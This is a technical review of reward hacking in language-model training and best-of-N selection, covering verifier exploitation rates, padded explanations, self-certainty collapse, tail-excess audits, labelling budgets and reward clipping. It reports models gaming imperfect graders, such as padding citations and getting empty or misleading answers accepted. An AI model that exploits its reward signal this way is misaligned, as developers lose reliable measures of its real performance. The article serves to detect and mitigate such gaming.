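| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 49% | 23.6% | 21.7% | Stayed close to GPT-4o's |
| The same model, fine-tuned to grade | 73% | 62% | 29.5% | 35.0% | Diverged near iteration 450 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 90% | 78% | 0.2% | 0.2% | Stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's |

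The results show that accuracy on recorded answers does not guarantee resistance to exploitation. They do not show that accuracy makes a verifier easier to exploit, since the most accurate of the three was also the most resistant. Another fine-tuned verifier, general-verifier, also accepted 22.1% of answers with misleading openings, despite a precision of 90% and a recall of 86%.

Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers like xVerify, which they call discriminative, over generative ones that write out their reasoning. They suggest that a misleading answer can steer the written reasoning, and that training on verdicts alone teaches a verifier to ignore irrelevant text. Size does not explain the difference in resistance, because a version of xVerify with only 0.5 billion parameters was just as resistant. But another team trained xVerify on its own data, which might explain the difference, so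 the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the reasoning.

The first row of the table shows that a known weakness in a verifier does not always lead to reward hacking. The original verifier accepted nearly a quarter of the empty symbols, but the answering model never exploited this during training. Huang and colleagues think the model was too weak to find the error. A stronger model might have found it, and the same model might have found it in a longer run or with a different seed.

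Large differences in accuracy still matter. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training against judges with 81% accuracy or less made the model worse, while training against judges with 92% or more improved it.

### Weak and strong rubric graders

A rubric grader's total score is graded, but it is a sum of yes-or-no verdicts on separate criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures how many of the verdicts a model gains during training are wrong. Every 25 iterations, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these newly credited criteria that all three models on a reference panel reject:

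$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}.$$

Here w is a criterion's weight in the rubric, N is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Requiring all three models to agree makes the estimate conservative, but the panel can still be wrong.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. The table compares each grader's errors on the starting model's answers with the exploitation rate during training.

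| Grader | Subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate is much higher than the initial error rate partly because it counts only changes. If a grader's verdict on a borderline criterion keeps flipping, each flip to "yes" counts as a new credit. The rate can also rise because the model runs out of genuine improvements. Comparing the two graders is therefore more informative than any single figure. With the weak grader, wrong credits made up a growing share of the credits the model gained. Larger answering models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on medical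 questions.

When the model was trained against the weak grader, its scores from the reference panel plateaued. But its score on HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score was still rising at the last checkpoint.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the grader gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In another 35%, it gave credit for something the answer had left unstated, and in the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or an answer that only matched the general topic. The similar proportions suggest that better graders make fewer mistakes of every kind but still make some of each.

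A better grader also doesn't fix a bad rubric, because training can make answers worse even when the grader judges every criterion correctly. Gupta and Joshi found that on 78.4% of prompts, strong judges that didn't see the rubric preferred the starting model's answer to that of the model trained with the strong grader. Training had made answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate and less concise.

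The exploitation rate is calculated over individual criteria, regardless of the answer's total score, so it doesn't show whether answers near full marks had more wrongly credited criteria than answers with mid-range scores.

Strong judges do not always measure the true reward reliably. Gupta and Joshi describe training against judges that reason before they grade, which produced answers that also got undeservedly high scores from the stronger judge used as the reference.

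### An audit before training

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an automated system's action based on ten features, such as the tool it would use and the user's role. The model must explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can check which features matter in each case.

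The true reward, which they call faithfulness, combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of the necessary features that the explanation cites. Apart from small penalties for length and for stating the wrong decision, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The sufficiency proxy, one of the imperfect verifiers, checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so citing extra features never lowers an explanation's score. If three features matter and an explanation cites those three plus five others, the proxy gives it the maximum score, but its F₁ is only 0.55.

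They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against this proxy for 150 steps. On 96 held-out cases, the proxy score reached 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With a second seed, the true reward fell to 0.639. Training on the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs. The model trained on the proxy learned to pad its explanations. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first proxy run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second.

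Of the training studies discussed here, this one links reward hacking most directly to high scores, because the reward is graded and padding receives close to the maximum score. However, the proxy is a hand-written formula. When Arunkumar and colleagues used a language model as the verifier, the true reward rose to 0.865, about the same as with the exact reward, but they ran this only once.

The verifiers were audited on explanations generated for 60 cases, without using the model that the verifiers would train. The explanations were faithful, incomplete, padded or wrong in other known ways. A verifier's selection error is the probability that it prefers the worse of two such explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. The audit also classed a verifier as optimistic if it overrated the explanations on average, or pessimistic if it underrated them.

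| Verifier | Selection error | Average bias | True reward after training (0.731 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.208 | Optimistic | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | Optimistic | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 0.504 | Optimistic | 0.714 |
| 15% random errors in reading the citations | 0.143 | Pessimistic | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | Pessimistic | 0.865 |

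The judge's figures come from a separate audit on the training tasks. The verifier that checked only the stated decision gave full marks almost immediately, and 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal. The random errors lowered the true reward about as much as the sufficiency proxy did, but the verifier's score fell too, so this was not reward hacking.

Across 13 runs, Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the formula

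$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u,$$

where damage is the shortfall in true reward compared with training on the exact reward, s is the selection error on the training tasks, and u is the share of steps that provide a learning signal. The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. Optimistic errors do more harm, they suggest, because they reward a bad behaviour that the model can learn, whereas pessimistic errors mostly waste good answers.

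They fitted this formula after the runs had finished, and its coefficients did not replicate when they repeated the experiments with different software and models. The sufficiency proxy did some damage in all ten repeat runs, and more than two standard errors of damage in seven. But the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and they could not explain the difference. The audit can therefore help a developer choose between verifiers, but it can't predict how much true reward a run will lose.

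One of the repeat experiments suggests that a model must be good enough at the task before it can exploit the proxy. Phi-3.5-mini lost only 0.017 when its starting score was 0.672. When more fine-tuning raised the starting score to 0.764, the model lost 0.087.

The selection error comes from an ordinary pairwise test on specially written answers. The test revealed the sufficiency proxy's weakness because Arunkumar and colleagues had included padded explanations. Without them, the proxy would have looked much better. A developer who doesn't know which shortcut a model will find may not think to include answers that use it.

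Learned verifiers with graded scores have failed in training too. Gupta and Joshi report experiments that used process reward models to reward whole answers instead of single steps. In one, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. In another, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the answers, so wording accounted for much of the gain. These figures are averages over all answers, so they don't show how the errors were spread across the score range.

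### The model's own certainty as the reward

Some researchers train a model by rewarding it for being certain, which requires neither a separate verifier nor a reference answer. One measure of certainty, called self-certainty, is higher when the model concentrates its predictions on a few possible next tokens. Another is majority voting, in which the model answers a question many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one.

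Majority voting can reward most answers correctly even when the majority is often wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. This is possible because when the majority is wrong, most wrong answers still differ from it and correctly receive no reward.

Training then makes the most common answer more common, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 40% of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, the average reward rises from 45% to 100% while correctness falls from 40% to zero. In another study, the most common answer was wrong on 26% of the problems in MATH-500 and 73% of those in the AIME 2024 competition, which are harder.

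Such training can still help for a while. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. But in larger training runs, every reward based only on the model's own outputs led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run with majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

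For self-certainty, it matters whether the scoring model changes during training. In one experiment, a fixed copy of the starting model scored the answers, and the model being trained learned to exploit it near step 100. When the model being trained scored its own answers, this failure did not appear within 150 steps. Other researchers trained for longer and found that self-scoring also led to collapse.

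Average accuracy can hide the loss of specific abilities. Gupta and Joshi report that across three models trained with majority voting, the share of problems answered correctly on the first try stayed level or rose. But the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%.

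## How to measure the risk before and during optimisation

Most standard tests of a verifier average over all answers and give the top-scoring ones almost no weight. To measure the risk, a developer has to check directly whether the highest-scoring answers are correct. The developer has to repeat this check during training because the model's answers keep changing.

### What accuracy and calibration error leave out

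Pairwise accuracy barely changed when the invented verifier from earlier had a defect in its top 1% of scores. Ordinary calibration error misses the defect too. To calculate it, a developer sorts answers into bins by the verifier's stated probability, then averages the gap between that probability and the share of answers that are correct:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{share correct}_b - \text{stated probability}_b\big|,$$

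where n_b of the n answers fall in bin b. Suppose the invented verifier's probabilities are exactly right for the lowest 99% of scores, and that it states about 0.80 in the top 1%, where only 10% of answers are correct. The gap there is 70 points, but it has a weight of only 0.01, so the calibration error is 0.7 points. Most developers would call that excellent, yet best-of-64 with this verifier does worse than a single random draw.

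Wide bins can hide a defect even from a developer who looks at each bin separately. The other invented verifier from earlier rarely gives correct answers a score very close to 1. Of the answers it scores above 0.9, 69% are correct, but of those it scores 0.999, only 7% are. A chart with ten equal bins would show only the 69% figure.

A test of a verifier for best-of-N has to measure how well it ranks answers to the same prompt, because best-of-N depends only on ranks. A large calibration error therefore doesn't always mean that selection is risky. Even a perfectly calibrated verifier can be useless for selection. For example, suppose a verifier gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.1 to every answer to a hard one, and these are the true success rates. Its calibration error is zero, but all answers to the same question get the same score, so the scores can't be used to choose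 between them.

### Tail excess and the choice of a cap

Tail excess applies to a top band of any width. For the answers above score quantile τ, Gui and colleagues define it as

$$T_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 \big(Q(u) - \mu\big)\,du,$$

where μ is the average true reward of all answers. With τ = 0.99, the band is the top 1%. A negative value means that the verifier's favourite answers are worse than random ones.

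The width of the band should match the planned N, because best-of-N draws mostly on the top 1/N of scores. For the verifier with the 1% defect, the tail excess is −0.40 in the top 1% but +0.22 in the top eighth. A developer who checked only the top eighth would approve the verifier and might then use it at N = 64.

A positive tail excess doesn't show that the planned N is the best one. If the calibration curve Q peaks at 0.9 and falls to 0.6 at the very top, with an overall average of 0.5, the top band still beats a random draw, but a smaller N would do better. To find the best N, a developer needs an estimate of the whole curve. The procedure has six steps:

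1. Sample the same number of answers, K, to each of several hundred prompts, using the answering model and sampling settings planned for deployment.
2. Score every answer in the exact input format that selection will use, and rank the answers within each prompt.
3. Label the top-ranked answers with a method that does not share the verifier's errors, such as unit tests, known final answers or expert graders. Label the rest too if checking is automatic, or a random sample of them if it is expensive.
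4. Average the labels at each rank over all prompts to estimate Q, and calculate the tail excess. If answers tie, give each of them the average label of the tied group.
5. Split the prompts into two halves. If the tail excess is negative on the first half, choose the N with the highest estimated true reward there as a cap. Otherwise keep the planned N.
6. Measure on the second half how much the cap improves on the planned N, then swap the halves and repeat.

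The split, called cross-fitting, prevents a cap from looking good by luck. Suppose eight caps are equally good, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 2 points each. On average, the best-looking cap will seem almost 3 points better than it is. Splitting by prompt also keeps all answers to the same question in the same half.

### How well tail excess predicted harm

Gui and colleagues tested the procedure on the 65 pairs of task and reward model described earlier, again using the top four of 32 answers as the band. They split the data for each pair in half, chose a cap on each half and tested it on the other, which gave 130 tests. The cap produced a statistically supported gain in nine of them. Eight of the nine were on MBPP+ (short Python programs) and one was on GPQA (science questions).

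They then tested how well three measures from the first half predicted these nine cases. The ROC AUC is the probability that a measure ranks a random case where the cap helped as riskier than a random case where it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision reflects the share of flagged cases in which the cap did help, and guessing gives about 0.07.

| Measure | Needs labels? | ROC AUC (95% interval) | Average precision (95% interval) |
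|---|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | Yes | 0.983 (0.954–0.998) | 0.825 (0.449–0.973) |
| Pairwise rank accuracy | Yes | 0.972 (0.927–0.995) | 0.747 (0.337–0.953) |
| Spread of the top scores | No | 0.355 (0.133–0.589) | 0.057 (0.026–0.117) |

These data do not show whether tail excess identifies failing reward models better than rank accuracy does. The difference in ROC AUC is 0.012, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.042, and the interval for the difference in average precision also includes zero. The reward models that failed on MBPP+ ranked pairs of programs poorly overall, so either measure could identify them. Tail excess should have an advantage when a verifier ranks well overall and fails only among its highest-scored answers, but such cases appeared only in the simulations. Widening the band from the top two answers to the top eight raised the ROC AUC only from 0.972 to 0.976.

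The caps raised correctness by an average of 0.85 points across all 65 pairs (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68), compared with always using N = 32. On the six pairs with a negative tail excess, they raised it by 9.2 points. These six pairs account for the entire average gain, so the caps made almost no difference elsewhere. For four of the six, the best N was 1, which means not using the reward model at all. Much of the benefit therefore came from rejecting bad reward models rather than from adjusting N.

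A softer selection rule did about as well as the caps. It picks an answer at random, giving higher-ranked answers a higher probability, and uses the first half of the data to set how strongly rank matters. It gained 0.68 points over all pairs and 9.2 on the six. The difference from the caps could be due to chance, but the caps have the practical advantage of identifying which combination of task and model is at risk.

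### What the scores alone can show

Labels are often the most expensive part of a test, so researchers have looked for warning signs in the scores themselves. One method is the log-survival plot, which plots the logarithm of the share of answers scoring above t against t. As t rises, the curve gets steeper if the tail is Gaussian, stays straight if it is exponential, and flattens if it is heavy.

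If the verifier's errors are independent of a bounded true reward, the final steepness λ of this curve determines the average true reward that best-of-N approaches as N grows. For right-or-wrong answers, Gui and colleagues show that an extreme score multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by e^λ. The Laplace errors in the earlier table have λ = 1, so the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7.

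Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the scores of wrong answers only, which requires labels. If their independence assumption holds, a plot of all scores has the same final slope and needs no labels. Without that assumption, the unlabelled plot can mislead. For example, for the verifier that rarely scores correct answers near 1, the plot on the logit scale ends in a straight line with λ = 1, which suggests that 73% of the answers with extreme scores are correct, when almost none are. Plotting correct and wrong answers separately would reveal the problem, because the curve for correct answers falls twice as steeply.

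The Hill estimator measures how heavy a tail is. It uses the k highest scores, from X₍₁₎ down to X₍ₖ₎, and compares them with the next one:

$$H = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(k+1)}}.$$

If the share of scores above t falls as t^(−ν), H estimates 1/ν, so a larger H means a heavier tail. Best-of-Tails, a 2026 method by Hsu and colleagues, uses H to select more cautiously when the tail is heavier.

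Because the estimator uses ratios, it depends on where the score scale has its zero. With top scores of 10, 8 and 6 and a next score of 5, H is 0.45. Adding 5 to every score reduces H to 0.25, which suggests a much lighter tail, even though the addition doesn't change a Bradley–Terry reward model's predictions. A developer therefore has to normalise the scores first, and the choice of normalisation affects the result. The choice of k also affects it, because a small k gives a noisy estimate and a large k includes scores outside the tail.

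Yano and colleagues propose tail-tension stopping, a rule for deciding when to stop sampling. After each new answer, the rule fits a mixture of two Gaussian distributions to the scores so far. It treats the group with the higher mean as correct answers and the other as wrong ones. If the lower group has the wider spread, the rule estimates the crossover point n* described earlier. Sampling stops once the number of answers is at least 32 and has reached n*, and the rule selects the highest-scoring one. With the GSM8K score statistics quoted earlier, the rule would stop after about 120 answers if the fit were perfect.

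The main test used RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model for which hacking was particularly frequent. On the problems where hacking occurred, the rule was more accurate than ordinary best-of-N and used far fewer samples. On problems where accuracy kept rising, the rule did not improve accuracy, as expected, since stopping early there can only lose correct answers.

The rule depends on the two fitted groups matching correct and wrong answers. If nearly every answer to a problem is wrong, the groups may be two kinds of wrong answer. Yano and colleagues say that mix-ups are rare with well-trained reward models, and they add a safeguard against them. They acknowledge that the rule needs more study when scores are far from Gaussian or wrong answers score higher on average. The rule also requires at least 32 draws, so it would not have helped on MBPP+, where the best N was 1 or 2 for all six failing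 reward models.

### Why one score-only method works and another fails

Statistics that use only the scores cannot show whether optimisation is safe, because that also depends on which answers are correct. In the earlier Gaussian example with σ_w = 1.5 and half of all answers correct, accuracy peaks at N = 5 and then falls towards zero. If correct and wrong answers swap their score distributions, accuracy instead drops to about 35% at N = 5 and then climbs towards 100%. The overall distribution of scores is the same in both cases, so every statistic computed from the scores alone is also the same.

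Tail-tension stopping resolves the ambiguity by assuming that correct answers have the higher mean score. This assumption held in all 18 comparisons that Yano and colleagues reported, but it would probably have failed on MBPP+, where four of the six failing reward models tended to rank wrong programs above correct ones. The score spread in the other study involves no assumption about which answers are correct. A wide spread at the top might come from excellent or terrible answers, so it is not surprising that the spread failed to predict harm.

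The two tests also had different aims. Gui and colleagues tested whether a measure can identify the few dangerous combinations among many safe ones. Yano and colleagues tested whether stopping early helps with a reward model already known to cause trouble, so their success does not show that the rule could distinguish a safe reward model from a dangerous one. Comparing the average scores of correct and wrong answers in a small labelled sample is one easy way to check the assumption.

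### A labelling budget

The number of labels a developer needs depends on the claim they have to support. If m independently sampled answers contain no errors, the true error rate is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most

$$1 - \delta^{1/m}.$$

With no errors among 300 labelled answers, the bound at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) is 0.99%. One error would raise it to about 1.6%, and three errors to about 2.6%.

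To find 300 answers in the top 1% of scores, a developer has to score about 30,000 answers, but only the 300 need labels. For the top 0.1%, the developer would have to score about 300,000. Scoring an answer usually costs much less than having an expert label it, so the total cost tends to depend mainly on the number of labels when the band is moderately wide, and on the number of scored answers when it is very narrow.

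The bound assumes that the labels are independent, and answers to the same prompt usually are not, since a verifier that misjudges one may misjudge the others in the same way. Consider two ways to reach 30,000 answers:

- With 300 prompts and 100 answers to each, the developer labels the top answer to each prompt. If the prompts are a random sample of those the model will face, the labels are independent and the 0.99% bound holds.
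- With 30 prompts and 1,000 answers to each, the developer labels the top ten for each. In the worst case, all ten are right or wrong together, so there are only 30 independent observations and the bound rises to 9.5%.

The first design bounds the error rate of best-of-100, because each labelled answer is the highest-scoring of 100 draws. Such an answer falls in the true top 1% of scores only 63% of the time. The best-of-100 error rate is more useful than the top-1% error rate to a developer who plans to use N = 100, but it provides little reassurance about N = 10,000.

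Detecting a negative tail excess can take a similar number of labels. Suppose half of all answers are correct, but only 45% of those in the top band are. Even if the developer knows the overall average exactly, they need about 380 independent labels to get an interval of ±5 points around the band's average.

Developers need fewer labels if they fix the score threshold before looking at the labels than if they test many thresholds on the same ones. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, calculates the fewest labels that can support a guarantee. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence, a developer needs at least 22 error-free answers above a threshold fixed in advance. With a simple correction for choosing among 20 thresholds, the minimum rises to 51.

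### Guarantees that selection breaks

Instead of estimating Q, a developer can use labelled answers to find a score threshold above which few answers are wrong, and accept only answers that pass it. Statistical methods can guarantee the error rate among accepted answers for any shape of score distribution, but only if future answers come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Best-of-N changes the distribution of answers.

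The guarantee can fail even if selection has no effect on accuracy. Suppose a model always answers the easy half of the questions correctly and the hard half wrongly, and the verifier's threshold accepts 50% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. If the model samples one answer per question, 4% of the accepted answers are wrong. With best-of-32, the top-scoring answer passes the threshold for almost all the easy questions and 48% of the hard ones, so 32% of the accepted answers are wrong. Within each question, the verifier's highest scores are no less reliable than before, so a test for a negative tail excess would not detect the problem.

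Balaji measured this effect with two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-4B, on GSM8K maths problems. The verifiers were simple classifiers trained to predict whether a solution is correct. One used the model's token probabilities, and another, called a probe, used its internal activations. Balaji set thresholds on ordinary answers from half the problems, applied them to best-of-n winners from the other half, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. The target was the model's ordinary error rate on a separate set of problems, which was 16% for Qwen3.5-4B and 10% for Qwen3-4B.

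A corrected version set the threshold on best-of-n winners as well, which restores the guarantee. The table shows the error rate of accepted answers divided by the target error rate, so values above 1 violate the guarantee. It also shows the average share of answers the corrected version accepted.

| Model and verifier | Error ÷ target, n = 1 | Error ÷ target, n = 32 | Corrected: accepted at n = 1 | Corrected: accepted at n = 32 |
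|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 0.70 | 0.69 | 8.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, token probabilities | 0.92 | 1.25 | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, token probabilities | 0.78 | 1.12 | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.87 | 1.52 | 2.6% | 0.0% |

The uncorrected thresholds missed the target at n = 32 in three of the four cases. In those three cases, the corrected thresholds accepted at most 0.5% of answers, so their guarantee was valid but almost useless. The exception was the strongest verifier, whose selections made the answers more accurate and the target easier to meet.

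The acceptance rates are low mostly because the method often returns no threshold when labels are scarce. This can make a guarantee look stronger than it is, because returning nothing counts as a success. A method allowed to fail on 10% of data sets could return a threshold for only 5% of them, be wrong every time, and still meet its guarantee. In one of Balaji's simulations, the method returned a threshold for 0.4% of data sets, and 69% of those thresholds missed the target. Most missed it only slightly, but a developer should still check how often a method returns a threshold as well as how often it fails overall.

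A guarantee can also fail when the task changes. Balaji applied thresholds set on GSM8K to other benchmarks, in 72 combinations of model, benchmark and verifier. The error rate exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the new task's ordinary error rate was above the target, and in none of the other 27. Labels from easy prompts are therefore weak evidence of how a threshold will perform on hard ones.

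### Repeated audits during training

Reinforcement learning changes the distribution of answers at every step, so a threshold or cap measured on the starting model soon goes out of date. A developer can roughly estimate the trained model's true reward by multiplying the weight of each recorded answer by exp(S/β), as the exact solution of KL-penalised training does. But if one answer among 10,000 scores 1 point above the rest and β = 0.1, it receives 69% of the total weight, and the estimate depends mostly on a single label. The estimate also cannot include answers that the starting model never gave.

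Repeated audits avoid this problem by sampling from the current model. At regular checkpoints, the developer generates several answers to each of a fixed set of prompts that training doesn't use, scores them with the training verifier, and takes the top-scoring answer to each prompt. If the verifier only accepts or rejects answers, the developer takes a random accepted answer instead. Held-out verifiers, whose scores never enter the reward, then grade the selected answers, and people or programs check a sample.

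This arrangement fits a trade-off that Wan and colleagues describe after comparing roughly 150 verifiers for robots. Verdicts that require few resources and come early and often tend to be less informative about whether the robot did the task. Training needs a verifier that uses few resources per answer because it scores so many answers, but an audit of a few hundred answers can use a more reliable check that requires more.

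Two experiments described earlier included parts of such an audit. The study of rubric graders used a panel to measure the exploitation rate, and Huang and colleagues compared their training reward with grades from GPT-4o. Unlike the pre-training audit by Arunkumar and colleagues, such comparisons can reveal shortcuts that nobody had thought of.

Audits have to be frequent enough to catch a sudden failure. Most of the runs that collapsed to empty answers did so within about 170 steps, so an audit every 200 steps would have come too late.

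A panel of held-out verifiers helps only if its members make different mistakes. If each of three verifiers accepts 10% of wrong answers, all three will accept the same wrong answer 0.1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when their errors are identical. Verifiers from different model families, combined with other kinds of checks, such as running code, should share fewer errors. Labels from people or programs are still needed to find the mistakes that the whole panel makes.

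If the developer uses the panel to choose the best checkpoint, the winning checkpoint's high score may be partly due to the panel's errors. The developer should therefore reserve one check for the final model.

Repeated testing also weakens statistical bounds. If a developer runs 20 independent audits of 300 answers each and calculates a 95% confidence bound from each audit, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 64%. An audit of 300 answers that finds no errors gives an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. To have 95% confidence in all 20 bounds at once, the developer must either accept a bound of about 2% for such an audit or label about 600 answers each time to keep the bound at 1%.

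| Measure | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Labelled correct and wrong answers to the same prompts | Defects confined to the highest scores |
| Calibration error | Stated probabilities and labels | Small top bands, and ranking within a prompt |
| Tail excess | Labels for the top band and an estimate of the overall average | Defects narrower than the band, and falls that stay above average |
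| Cross-fitted cap | Labels across the score range, and two separate halves of the prompts | Anything beyond the tested N, and changes of model or task |
| Log-survival plot | Many scores, and labels to separate correct from wrong answers | Which answers are correct, if there are no labels |
| Hill estimator | Many scores on a suitable scale | Which answers are correct, and harmful light tails |
| Tail-tension stopping | At least 32 scores per prompt in two roughly Gaussian groups | Failures at small N, and cases where wrong answers score higher on average |
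| Guaranteed threshold | Independent labels from answers selected in the same way as future ones | Later changes in selection, model or task |
| Repeated training audit | Fresh answers, held-out verifiers and some reliable labels | Errors the panel shares, and failures between checkpoints |

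## Clipping, bounding and rescaling the reward

If an audit shows that a verifier's highest scores are unreliable, a developer can keep the verifier and change how much reward each score gives. Capping or compressing high scores removes most of what an optimiser gains by pushing them higher. But the optimiser still gains from producing confident false positives, because they receive close to the maximum reward, as excellent answers do.

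### Clipping the reward and clipping the update

"Clipping" has two meanings in reinforcement learning. Reward clipping limits the score itself. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, instead clips changes to the model, and GRPO uses the same rule. Let ρ be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer, and let A be the advantage. Both algorithms maximise the average of

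$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces a ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, training gains nothing by raising a token's probability more than 20% in one round. The next round starts from the new probability, though, so 35 rounds can take a token from 0.1% to above 50%. Update clipping can therefore slow reward hacking, but it doesn't limit the reward that hacking earns.

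*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that ρ is exactly 1 while the current model is still identical to the one that wrote the answers. Update clipping therefore has no effect when a trainer makes only one update per batch, because ρ never reaches the limits.

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of clipping on models that learned to write longer answers because the reward model favoured length. For answers of equal length, a tighter update clip raised the best results by about 2.5 points on their win score. Clipping rewards to between −c and c also helped for some values of c, but c = 1 could hinder learning by hiding the difference between good and better answers. They found no simple rule for choosing the update clip's limit, ε, when they used both kinds together.

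### Four ways to reshape a score

| Method | Reward for an answer with score r |
|---|---|
| Hard clip | min(r, c) |
| Threshold | 1 if r ≥ c, otherwise 0 |
| Centred sigmoid | σ(r − r_ref) |
| Centred log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref) |

Here r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Subtracting it, which is called centring, means that an answer scoring the same as the reference gets zero. Without centring, a ceiling of 5 might affect half the answers to one prompt and none to another.

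The log-sigmoid comes from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), which calls an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this has probability σ(r − r_ref). To sample from the starting model's answers given that they are good, training should multiply each answer's probability by σ(r − r_ref). KL-penalised training with β = 1 multiplies it by e raised to the reward, so the reward has to be log σ(r − r_ref). The log-sigmoid almost eliminates the tenfold advantage that raw logits give an answer rated 0.999 over one rated 0.99.

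In the experiments, a small PaLM 2 model trained on this reward beat one trained on raw scores at every KL divergence tested. It also relied less on the shortcuts of formatting answers as lists and advising users to consult a professional. Centring alone had no effect, as the theory predicts, because it shifts all rewards for a prompt equally. Applying the log-sigmoid without centring made results worse.

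If the reference score is too low, nearly all answers sit on the flat part of the curve and training has little to learn from. If it is too high, they sit where the curve is almost straight, and their scores are hardly compressed. Wang and colleagues used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores as the reference for helpfulness, and the scores of stock refusals for harmlessness.

### An example with three kinds of answer

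Suppose a model produces ordinary answers with probability 0.9, good answers with probability 0.099 and exploits with probability 0.001. The verifier scores them 0, 2 and 8, but only good answers have value. The exact solution of KL-penalised training gives the following shares of the three types.

| Kind of answer | Before training | Raw score, β = 1 | Clip at 2, β = 1 | Clip at 2, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
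| Ordinary | 90% | 19% | 55% | 0.3% |
| Good | 9.9% | 16% | 45% | 98.7% |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 65% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

With raw scores, no β gives more than 26% good answers, because any penalty weak enough to strongly favour good answers favours exploits even more. With the clip, good answers and exploits receive the same reward, so the ratio of good answers to exploits stays at 99 to 1 however weak the penalty is. The clip removes the extra reward for an extreme score, but an exploit still gets a higher reward than an ordinary answer, and at β = 0.25 exploits are ten times as common as before training.

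A threshold at 2 gives the same shares if β is halved, since a passing answer earns 1 instead of 2. In general, an exact optimiser with a pass-or-fail reward keeps the starting model's mix of correct and wrong answers within the accepted set. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows that this can be a disadvantage. In one of its experiments, training without a KL penalty made accepted wrong answers rarer. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled this improvement and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

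The clip must not be much higher than the scores of good answers. A clip at 5 instead of 2 limits exploits to 8% of answers at β = 1, but they make up more than 99.9% at β = 0.25.

The sigmoid compresses the scores without making them equal. Centred on the score of an ordinary answer, it gives that answer a reward of 0.5, a good answer 0.88 and an exploit 0.9997. The share of good answers peaks at 92%, when β is about 0.06. When β is below about 0.026, exploits outnumber good answers. A bounded reward can therefore still lead to reward hacking if it keeps rising with the score.

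The calculation also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, where two answers with equal rewards keep their relative frequency. In practice, the exploit may be easier to learn. The accept-or-reject rewards in the earlier training experiments were already bounded, yet several of those runs collapsed.

### Ties under best-of-N

Applying a strictly increasing function such as the sigmoid to the reward doesn't change which response best-of-N picks or the result of the tail audit by Gui and colleagues, except through rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the sigmoid of every logit above about 6.2 rounds to exactly 1, which acts as an unintended hard clip.

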